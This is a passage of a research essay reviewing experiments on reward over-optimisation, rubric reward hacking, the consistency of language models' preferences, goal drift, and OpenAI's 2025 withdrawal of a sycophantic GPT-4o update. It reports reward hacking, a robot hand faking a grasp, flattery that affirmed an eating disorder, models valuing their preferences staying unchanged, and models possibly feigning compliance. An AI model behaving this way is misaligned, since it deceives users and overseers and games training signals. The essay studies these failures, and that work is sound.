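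Breaking an axiom doesn't guarantee moderation either. Suppose an agent ranks plans by the risk of a flood and considers anything else only when those risks are equal. It breaks continuity, because no chance of a full cauldron is worth any extra risk, yet no series of trades can make it lose money for certain. Every plan carries some risk of a flood, so the agent turns off the water to the workshop, and to the whole street if it can, to reduce the risk from one in a million to one in a billion. A rule about its own actions, such as never opening the tap more than once, would be safer, because the agent can satisfy it completely.

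An agent with preferential gaps can go to an extreme even while it follows Thornley's rule. Imagine an AI that divides 100 units of water a day between a town and a river, with 60 currently going to the town and 40 to the river. Under the partial ordering from the four-goods example, the AI has a preferential gap between any two divisions that use all the water. To save time, one step of its search scores every division by how much water the town will buy and passes on only the highest-scoring one, which gives the town all 100 units. The AI finds this no worse than the present division and adopts it. Later someone offers a division with 55 for the town and 40 for the river. The AI refuses, since that is worse than the 60 and 40 it gave up. It never makes a losing trade, but the river still gets no water.

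An outside observer would predict this AI very well by assuming that it maximises water sales, though its preferences contain no such goal. The scoring step decides every case that the preferences leave open, which here is almost every case. Commenters on *Let's look for coherence theorems* described a similar agent, one that gathers energy but can't compare energy at one time with energy at another. This agent could avoid being dominated by gathering a great deal at one moment and neglecting all other times.

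The river keeps running if we change one rule so that the AI replaces the current division only with a strictly better one. Then no other division of the same 100 units can replace the current one, whatever the scoring step proposes. But the AI will also keep the 60 and 40 split when the town's population or the river's wildlife changes in a way that would lead any sensible person to alter it.

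## Training experiments with learned and combined reward signals

The coherence theorems don't determine which score a system will search on, but during training the developers supply one and can observe the results as the system searches harder. Critics expect a score learned from people, or combined from many checks, to hold up better than a formula a programmer wrote.

### A learned score under pressure

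Detecting when optimisation against a reward model goes wrong requires people to judge many new answers, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. These smaller models were learned proxies, which they could check against the gold model at any time.

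They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model's parameters. To measure how far either method had gone, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, the same measure of drift as in Kwa and colleagues' theorems. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

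KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

As optimisation went on, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy's score went on climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gold score relative to the starting model, these formulas fit the curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
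- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how much is gained from early optimisation, and β sets how quickly the gains run out. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted, so they have no theoretical basis. But the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

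Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.5 (invented values). Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7, where it is 1.36 above its starting value. It falls back to its starting value at d = 7.4 and is lower beyond that.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of every gain in the proxy score is real and half is noise, so the gold score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. They had seen trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. This is edge instantiation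 on a small scale, with a proxy that is accurate on typical answers and wrong at the extreme.

Better reward learning reduced the problem. Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, so their results don't show how much human feedback would move the peak beyond the optimizer's reach. A penalty on drift acted like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

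The experiment was in some ways easier than real training because the gold model was always consistent, the proxies shared its architecture, and the set-up left out any gap between what people choose and what they want. Such a gap appeared in an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### Training without a separate scorer

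Some methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model that scores each answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods still over-optimise, which suggests that over-optimisation does not depend on having such a model. With GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better as the measure of quality, the reinforcement-learning formula above fitted the results well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

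This counts against the strongest version of the critics' objection. These methods still have a training objective, since they push the model towards preferred answers, but they use no explicit scorer, written or trained, for the model to exploit.

### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new human comparisons as the model changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if they split the total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model:

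R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This is k times the gain from a single round of length d/k. In the invented example, four rounds make the peak four times as high and move it four times as far out, to d = 10.9. With any fixed number of rounds, quality still peaks. But if the developers start a new round whenever the model has moved a fixed short distance, the formula has no peak, and quality rises in a straight line for as long as they continue.

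That supports revision, though it comes from algebra, not an experiment. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expected the result to fail beyond some number of rounds. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on updated proxies, it needs a judge who can still tell good results from bad at each review.

### Two rewards added together

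Combining several rewards might let them correct one another's mistakes. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of a reference reply. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the reference reply, such as asking a question or giving information. They averaged several other measures of the text's quality and variety as a stand-in for human ratings.

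When they trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score starts to fall the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The surface's highest point didn't match the two proxy points found separately, so a developer who stops each reward at its own proxy point will miss the best combination.

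Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards. That is plausible, because two rewards that rise together partly measure the same thing, so optimising one also raises the other. However, the surface was fitted to runs that each maximised a single reward, and those runs didn't vary the correlation. The surface's highest point also comes from the fit, and no run reached it. The experiment shows that the stopping points interact, but it is weaker evidence of how much correlation matters.

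Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the usual fixed reward weights with targets. One version keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to hit its proxy point. During training, a reward's weight grows when the reward is below its target and shrinks when it is above. This improved the evaluation score.

Like the last repair to the cauldron, this design settles for good enough, but it also picks the acceptable behaviour closest to the original model's, which makes strange answers unlikely. But the developers need to know where the proxy points are. Moskovitz and colleagues found them by repeatedly consulting their stand-in for human ratings, either over several runs or within a single one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single learned reward model and also needed a gold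 model to find the proxy point.

Another way to combine scorers is to train several reward models for the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) takes this approach, which, as its title indicates, reduces overoptimization. Several models are less likely to all overrate an odd answer than one model is to overrate it alone, although errors they all learned from the same comparisons would remain.

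### Checklists

By 2026 much of this research had moved to rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for judging an answer. A second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the total is the training reward. Rubrics come close to the kind of objective the critics describe, because the judge is a learned model, the list has many parts, and each task can have its own list.

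*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard way to turn the list into a number. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights),

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. Negative weights mark things to avoid. The paper's complaint is that easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one.

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give a weight of 5 to telling the person to call an ambulance and a weight of 1 to each of eight minor criteria, such as defining the medical terms. An answer that meets all the minor criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 8/13, or 0.62. That is higher than the 7/13, or 0.54, for an answer that tells the person to call an ambulance and meets two minor criteria.

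As an alternative, the paper discusses grouping criteria and giving credit only when an answer meets the whole group. If the ambulance and the two minor criteria in the second answer form a group worth 7, that answer still scores 0.54. The first answer now fails the group and drops to 6/13, or 0.46. The criteria are the same, so the change comes entirely from how they combine, as it did with the square roots in the four-goods example.

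A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still prefer the worse answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after rubric training, using strong language models as judges. Judges that follow the rubric prefer the trained model, but judges of the same class that assess overall quality without the rubric prefer the original. Training improves completeness and explicit coverage but makes answers wordier, less accurate and less relevant, because the rubric rewards those improvements more directly than it penalises those faults. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of trade-off when an objective leaves something out.

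*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this failure from a simpler one, in which the training judge credits answers for meeting criteria that stronger judges mark as unmet. It models the judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise, with biases that include a preference for long or flattering answers. Training goes wrong when it raises the bias instead of the true reward. A longer rubric doesn't remove a bias that affects every item on it.

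Three other 2026 papers try to repair the method. *RubricArmor* fixes defects in the rubric before training starts. *MetaRubric* revises the criteria and their weights during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original requirements. *Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric unchanged but scores a random selection of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the model to specialise in one list's quirks. *Rubric Dropout* also reports that, on tasks unlike those in training, rubric rewards show the same rise and decline that Gao and colleagues found. Random selection can't add a missing criterion, but revising the rubric can if someone or something notices the gap.

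### Keeping two quantities in balance

In all these experiments the objective was a proxy. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) instead gave already trained language models a correct objective with several parts and tested whether they kept to it. They ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, in simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps each. At every step, the model saw the current quantities and its rewards as text and replied with numbers.

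In one test, a model had to keep two independent quantities near a target of 100 while random changes pushed them up and down. It could add to either quantity or wait, and too much was as bad as too little. In another, it divided up to 10 units a step between two resources, and each further unit of a resource was worth less than the last, so an even split was best. Both models did well on a simpler version with a single bounded quantity, but with two quantities both sometimes let one run far past its target.

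Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish excerpts from runs that failed:

| Model and test | When the drift began | State at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two bounded quantities | step 42 | one quantity 227 above its target |
| GPT-4o mini, same test, another run | on and off from step 8, steadily from step 31 | one quantity 10,978 above its target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, diminishing returns | step 11 | totals of 1,076 and 154 |
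| GPT-4o mini, diminishing returns, with a hint to balance | step 6 | totals of 125 and 1,105 |

These runs show how early the drift can start, but the paper gives no failure rate. In a post about the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that the failures begin at different steps and favour different quantities, so averages would hide them. They add that some runs succeeded to the end, models that drifted usually didn't recover, and the hint notably improved results in the diminishing-returns test. The raw logs are public, so anyone could count the failures.

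The severity also varied. If each resource's value grew with the square root of its amount, Claude 3.5 Haiku's lopsided totals would be worth about 9% less than an even split. The run that ended 10,978 above a target of 100 was far worse.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models resemble runaway optimisers. The outcomes are similar, but in these runs the models were failing to optimise. The rewards correctly penalised excess, so a model good at maximising them would have stopped. In the worst run, each time GPT-4o mini added to the second quantity, it usually took five units more than the time before, going from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325. That looks a lot like a language model continuing a number pattern in its own earlier replies, which is one of the explanations the paper lists.

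The paper also suggests that training teaches models to keep maximising when they are uncertain, or that developers add rewards linearly, which favours putting everything into one objective, but it doesn't commit to any explanation. The models didn't strictly need their earlier replies to do the task, so running the tests without those replies would help separate these explanations. If the drift disappeared, copying would be the likely cause.

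The result is still a problem for the critics, because an objective with two parts, each with a sensible limit, didn't keep the models' behaviour moderate. It doesn't help the proponents much either, because they predict extremes from a strong search, and these came from a weak one.

### Bad scores and goals

Gao and colleagues' curves show answers getting worse as judged by the gold model. A padded answer is still recognisably an answer, so this is at most a mild case of edge instantiation. Their formula implies an unlimited loss as the distance d grows, but that is an extrapolation, and a model that only writes text has no physical surroundings to damage. They also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one didn't over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. That goes against the expectation that a more capable system does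 more damage when optimising the same flawed score. However, they tested only two sizes, and they warn that models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately might not follow this pattern.

The curve also does not show that the model has a goal. Best-of-n sampling never changes the language model, which writes all 60,000 answers. The over-optimisation comes from using the proxy to choose among them, so any search for high scores takes place outside the model.

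Reinforcement learning changes the model, but the same curve would appear whether the model had learned a habit of writing at length or an aim of scoring highly. An experimenter could try to distinguish the two by telling the trained model that a new grader prefers short answers. A model that aimed at high scores would write less, while one with only the habit would keep writing at length. The test is imperfect because a model that simply follows instructions would also write less. The same doubt applies to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because the model had begun to flatter its users.

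## Measurements of how consistent language models' preferences are

Researchers can't tell from one kind of behaviour, such as flattery, whether a trained model has an aim or only habits. Several research groups have therefore given models thousands of choices and checked whether a single objective could account for them. In these experiments, a model "prefers" an outcome if it picks that outcome more often than the alternatives when forced to choose.

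### Choices among 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question, usually ten times, and also swapped the order of the options. The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about a sample and concentrated on pairs where the preference looked close.

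They then fitted a formula to the answers. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying a little from one question to the next, along a bell curve with average μ and spread σ. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is 0.5 at zero and climbs towards 1 as its input grows. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has 0. If both spreads are 0.5, the model should pick the horse 92% of the time. If both spreads are 1, it should pick the horse only 76% of the time. Fitting means finding the averages and spreads that best match the recorded answers.

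The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better as models got larger. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences among three outcomes. The largest models had cycles in less than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models' utilities for gambles also came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of the possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require.

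To find out whether models act on these utilities, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. They counted how often the model named the option with its highest fitted utility. This rate rose with model size and passed 60% in the largest models. This is the study's most direct evidence that the utilities guide what models do. But the models only had to name an option, and even the largest often named one that didn't have the highest utility.

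When models had to choose between two outcomes but had no firm preference, some always picked "A" and others always picked "B", regardless of which outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders, which turned these answers into a 50–50 split, and treated the split as indifference. This greatly improved the fit to the rest of the data. But a preferential gap would produce the same split, so the method can't show whether the models' preferences are complete.

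GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept much the same utilities when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs. This is evidence against the idea that the models' preferences shift with every change of setting. However, none of these changes gives a model a reason to prefer different outcomes. When the researchers instead opened the prompt by telling a model that it was a named politician, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13, compared with 0.98 for Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. That one sentence changed most of the ranking, which fits the contextual form U(outcome, context) better than a fixed U(outcome).

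Retraining also changed the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 10,000 choices by a simulated assembly of American citizens, and the model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. In separate tests, larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

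### Better and worse versions of one outcome

A utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and philosophers have long argued that such a fit proves little. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single feature, which gave a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. One example in their instructions runs from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 then checked that the steps went from worse to better, and 100 of 146 ladders passed.

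They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. For each ladder and statement this gives seven win rates, which are the shares of trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome. If the model's preferences hold together, a better version should never win less often against the same statement:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its score is the percentage that never fall. The table shows the scores for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 and the share of curves in which a statistical test detected a reliable trend across the steps.

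| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Reliable trend, reasoning off | Reliable trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

GPT-5.4 mini, the middle size, scored higher than the largest GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results count against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues concede that the comparison is hard to interpret because companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. They speculate that this makes the small models more consistent.

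Reasoning raised the score at every size of GPT-5.4 but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5, an open model.

The study also challenges the claim that present models have coherent preferences. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the largest GPT-5.4 to choose between two steps of the same ladder, it picked the better one at least 99% of the time. But when it compared the steps with outside statements without reasoning, more than half of its curves broke the ladder's order. For example, a model might pick an average generator over a horse, the horse over an excellent generator, and the excellent generator over the average one, so its preferences run in a circle. Mazeika and colleagues rarely found such circles, perhaps because they drew triples at random from outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid, and few of those triples pose a dilemma.

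The test is strict, though. If the win rate independently had a 91.5% chance of not falling at each of the six steps up a ladder, the score would be only 58.6%. A curve also fails if the win rate drops from 0.95 to 0.90, although the model still prefers the ladder's outcome both times and its preferences aren't circular. So the failure rate overstates how often these preferences are circular.

The test also inflates some models' scores because a completely flat curve passes. A model that always picked the outside statement would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of reliable trends, 58.0%, and its curves were notably flat. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, turning reasoning on raised the score and reduced the share of reliable trends. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves.

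Ajayi and colleagues also report that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, which they connect to disagreement in the training text. This finding is weak because the two categories contain only one and three ladders, respectively.

Despite the failures, a simple statistical model predicted held-out choices far better with a ladder's real step numbers than with shuffled ones. The tested models seem to have a rough ranking that is unreliable in its details. A rough ranking can be enough to reach an extreme, because a search that compared the versions of one outcome directly, where the models were almost always consistent, would lead directly to the top of the ladder.

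### Consistent errors and random ones

An AI that settles on an extreme solution because its objective is flawed should make much the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in language models has this character. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

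The widget-making AI's score split in the same way. Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one. Suppose the right answer is 50. A model that always answers 60 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that answers 40 half the time and 60 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have an error of 100, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by error the "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this split that works on probabilities.

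Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, on repairing software, and on questions about a model's own safety. In every setting, the share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions draw longer reasoning, so this might only reflect difficulty. To check, they split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

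Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller, opposite effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model but Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more predictably, because the variance of an average of E independent answers is 1/E that of a single answer. Averaging works for an exam question, but an agent can't usually take an action 32 times and average the results.

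Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had both lower bias and lower variance. On easy questions variance fell faster than bias, so error-incoherence dropped. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to copy the steps of a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

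Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably be inconsistent and not correspond to a stable goal. This supports the critics, who doubt that real systems have stable goals.

### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM first objects to the definition of error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Under this definition, a model that almost never errs can be highly "incoherent" if its few mistakes are random. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, but could be extremely good at pursuing something harmful. RobertM also argues that the results on size lean against the paper's claim, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

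One of the researchers replied in the comments on the post. He accepted that "coherence" had confused readers, suggested a phrase like "cross-sample error-consistency", and apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. But he defended the paper, arguing that a capable model whose rare failures are random is less dangerous than one whose failures all serve the same wrong goal. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

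*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions that finding as well. A short chain of reasoning might justify only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one could justify any of them. Longer answers would then vary more for any model because of how the question is built. The critique doesn't dispute the correlation, but it makes it harder to conclude anything about the models. The objection applies better to the exam questions than to the software repairs, which have no list of answers to choose from.

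Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks had no serious flaw, because a correct answer or a passed test is close to what the designers want. This is the most important limit of their results for edge instantiation, because they expect bias to dominate as models improve if the objective itself is wrong.

Suppose again that the right answer is 50, but the objective gives its highest score to 60. A weak model's answers average 60 with a variance of 300, so its mean squared error is 10² + 300 = 400, and 75% of that is random. A stronger model's answers also average 60, but with a variance of 25, so its mean squared error is 125, and only 20% of that is random. Both models have the same flawed objective, but the stronger model's errors are mostly consistent.

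An AI's choices can vary widely between runs and still be extreme within each run. If the foundry's AI tossed a coin every day to choose between making only nails and making only spoons, an observer would record a lot of variance, but the AI would melt the town's railings for metal whichever it chose.

### Sticking to an assigned goal

Many deployed models get their goals from an instruction, so another way to test consistency is to assign a model a goal and see whether it keeps pursuing it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

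The drift score compares the share of the budget that went to suitable stocks with and without this pressure. If a model invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score is 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Drift also grew when a model had to pursue a temporary goal first, such as raising money, and then return to its main one. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns as the record of earlier steps got longer. This tendency is also one explanation for the runaway numbers in *BioBlue*.

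Every model drifted significantly less under a stronger instruction to treat profit as its "one and only goal" and ignore emissions completely. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. This complicates the critics' picture, because the models became steadier when the instruction left them only a single measurable aim. A user can write such an objective in a sentence or two, without any training.

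Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities to reach a goal that someone gives them. They compare a model's actual result with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can take as many noisy measurements of each block as it likes. Everitt and colleagues estimate its measuring ability from a separate test in which it only has to measure a block. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres, and a model with this ability could reach 17. If it builds one of 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 by building as tall a tower as its ability allows.

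Most of the eight models tested scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness, usually because they took fewer measurements than when measuring was the whole task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1.

Each extra measurement improves the expected tower by less than the one before. A strict maximiser with no penalty for measuring would keep going, as the cauldron's AI kept building machines to get from 99.9% to 99.99%. Stopping early looks like a fault in this test, but it would also prevent the AI from flooding the workshop. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness, so that the end doesn't justify every means. Their test can't show whether a model would use harmful means, because the block task doesn't offer any.

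### What a fitted utility function leaves open

A program that always picks the description that comes first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and Mazeika's formula could predict its choices almost perfectly. But the program doesn't try to bring about the events it picks, and it has no way to work out how. Consistent choices show that something ranks the options. To optimise, a system must also generate possible actions, predict what they would lead to, and choose among them by that ranking.

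Two findings by Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model's ranking reflects what the descriptions mean, unlike the alphabet program's. The researchers could predict the fitted utilities by applying a simple formula to a model's internal activity, and larger models favoured intermediate states that realistically lead to good results. Both findings still concern how a model rates situations that a researcher presents to it.

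The fitted function also assigns values only to the outcomes on the list. Edge instantiation is about options that nobody thought to list, such as molecular smiley faces. A researcher could use the formula for internal activity to score new descriptions and search for the highest-scoring one, but then the researcher would be doing the optimising rather than the language model. The search might find descriptions that the formula scores wrongly, since the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were reliable on typical answers and wrong on unusual ones.

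Finally, a utility function can be consistent and still favour balance. Mazeika and colleagues tested how models value different amounts of the same good, such as lives saved in various countries, and for many goods the utilities closely followed

U(N) = a · ln N + b.

A logarithm has diminishing returns, like the square roots in the four-goods example. A maximiser that added up such utilities would divide its resources in proportion to each good's weight, a, so a good with a tenth of another's weight would still get a tenth as much. Goods it placed no value on would get nothing. These curves could still encode values that most people would reject. GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues fitted each good separately, so it's an open question whether a model would add its utilities this way.

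A more capable model may not reveal its ranking so readily. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems improve, because a system with different aims might benefit from appearing compliant. If so, its answers to forced choices could be perfectly consistent but reflect the impression it wants to give rather than its preferences.

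### Whether stronger models will stay inconsistent

The critics' best evidence is that several models made choices that contradicted their own rankings, drifted from their goals or made random errors. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and later models may be more consistent.

Developers have a strong reason to remove incoherence. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that AI companies are keen to do well on a benchmark that rewards staying coherent over longer stretches of time, run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent that forgets its goal halfway through a month's work is hard to sell. The researcher who defended *The Hot Mess of AI* replied that companies work to reduce the overall number of errors and apply no real pressure to the mix of random and consistent ones. That distinction is fair, but the total matters more for long projects. An agent that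 makes very few errors will achieve its goal, and its remaining errors are little evidence of whether that goal is good.

He also argued that measured trends predict future systems better than thought experiments do, since trends in small models have often held in much larger ones. But the available trends conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more consistent as models grew larger, Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern, and Hägele and colleagues found that the relationship depends on the difficulty of the task.

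Consistency also depends partly on how people use a model. More explicit instructions kept the simulated fund managers on task, and letting GPT-5.4 reason made its choices more consistent, at least by the strict test. Averaging several attempts reduces random error in any model. A developer can combine all three without building a stronger model, so testing one model answering alone may understate how consistent a finished product is.

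However, some of these failures may come from conflicts in human writing, as Ajayi and colleagues suggest for religion and personal freedom. More training on the same writing might not resolve those conflicts, and a model could become very reliable at engineering while its views on religion stayed muddled. An engineering objective could then drive its behaviour consistently while its broader preferences were too inconsistent to restrain it.

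Another commenter on the post observed that a capable system needn't be very consistent to be dangerous. Google is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, but it can do far more. Similarly, a much more intelligent agent might overpower a more coherent rival despite wasting some effort on conflicting aims.

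## Deployed systems whose objectives were learned and then revised

Consistency tests measure a model at one point in time, so they can't show what happens when its developer keeps changing it. Critics cite constant revision as one reason to doubt edge instantiation. The evidence comes from cases where a system's objective went wrong and the developer intervened. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases, and the press has reported a third. The public was using the faulty model in only one of the three.

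### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update a few days later because the model had begun to flatter people. Its objective had most of the features that critics describe. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules of conduct, and whether users like it. OpenAI keeps trying new signals, and it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

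The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

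An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone removing honesty from the objective. Suppose the older signals score a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the older signals carry 70% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. At 60%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking flips at two thirds, and a developer who doesn't know the threshold can cross it with a small adjustment.

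OpenAI says that, besides paying users excessive compliments, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Training had moved the model towards behaviour that one signal overrated, as in the experiments on reward-model over-optimisation. The replies were harmful, but they were still recognisable as replies and far from anything like molecular smiley faces.

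Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The evidence that they liked it came partly from thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that had helped cause the problem. A check that relies on the same proxy as training tends to miss errors that the proxy caused.

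OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could do this before it fully understood the cause because it still had the old model. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and restoring the old model could not undo the effects of any advice they had already followed.

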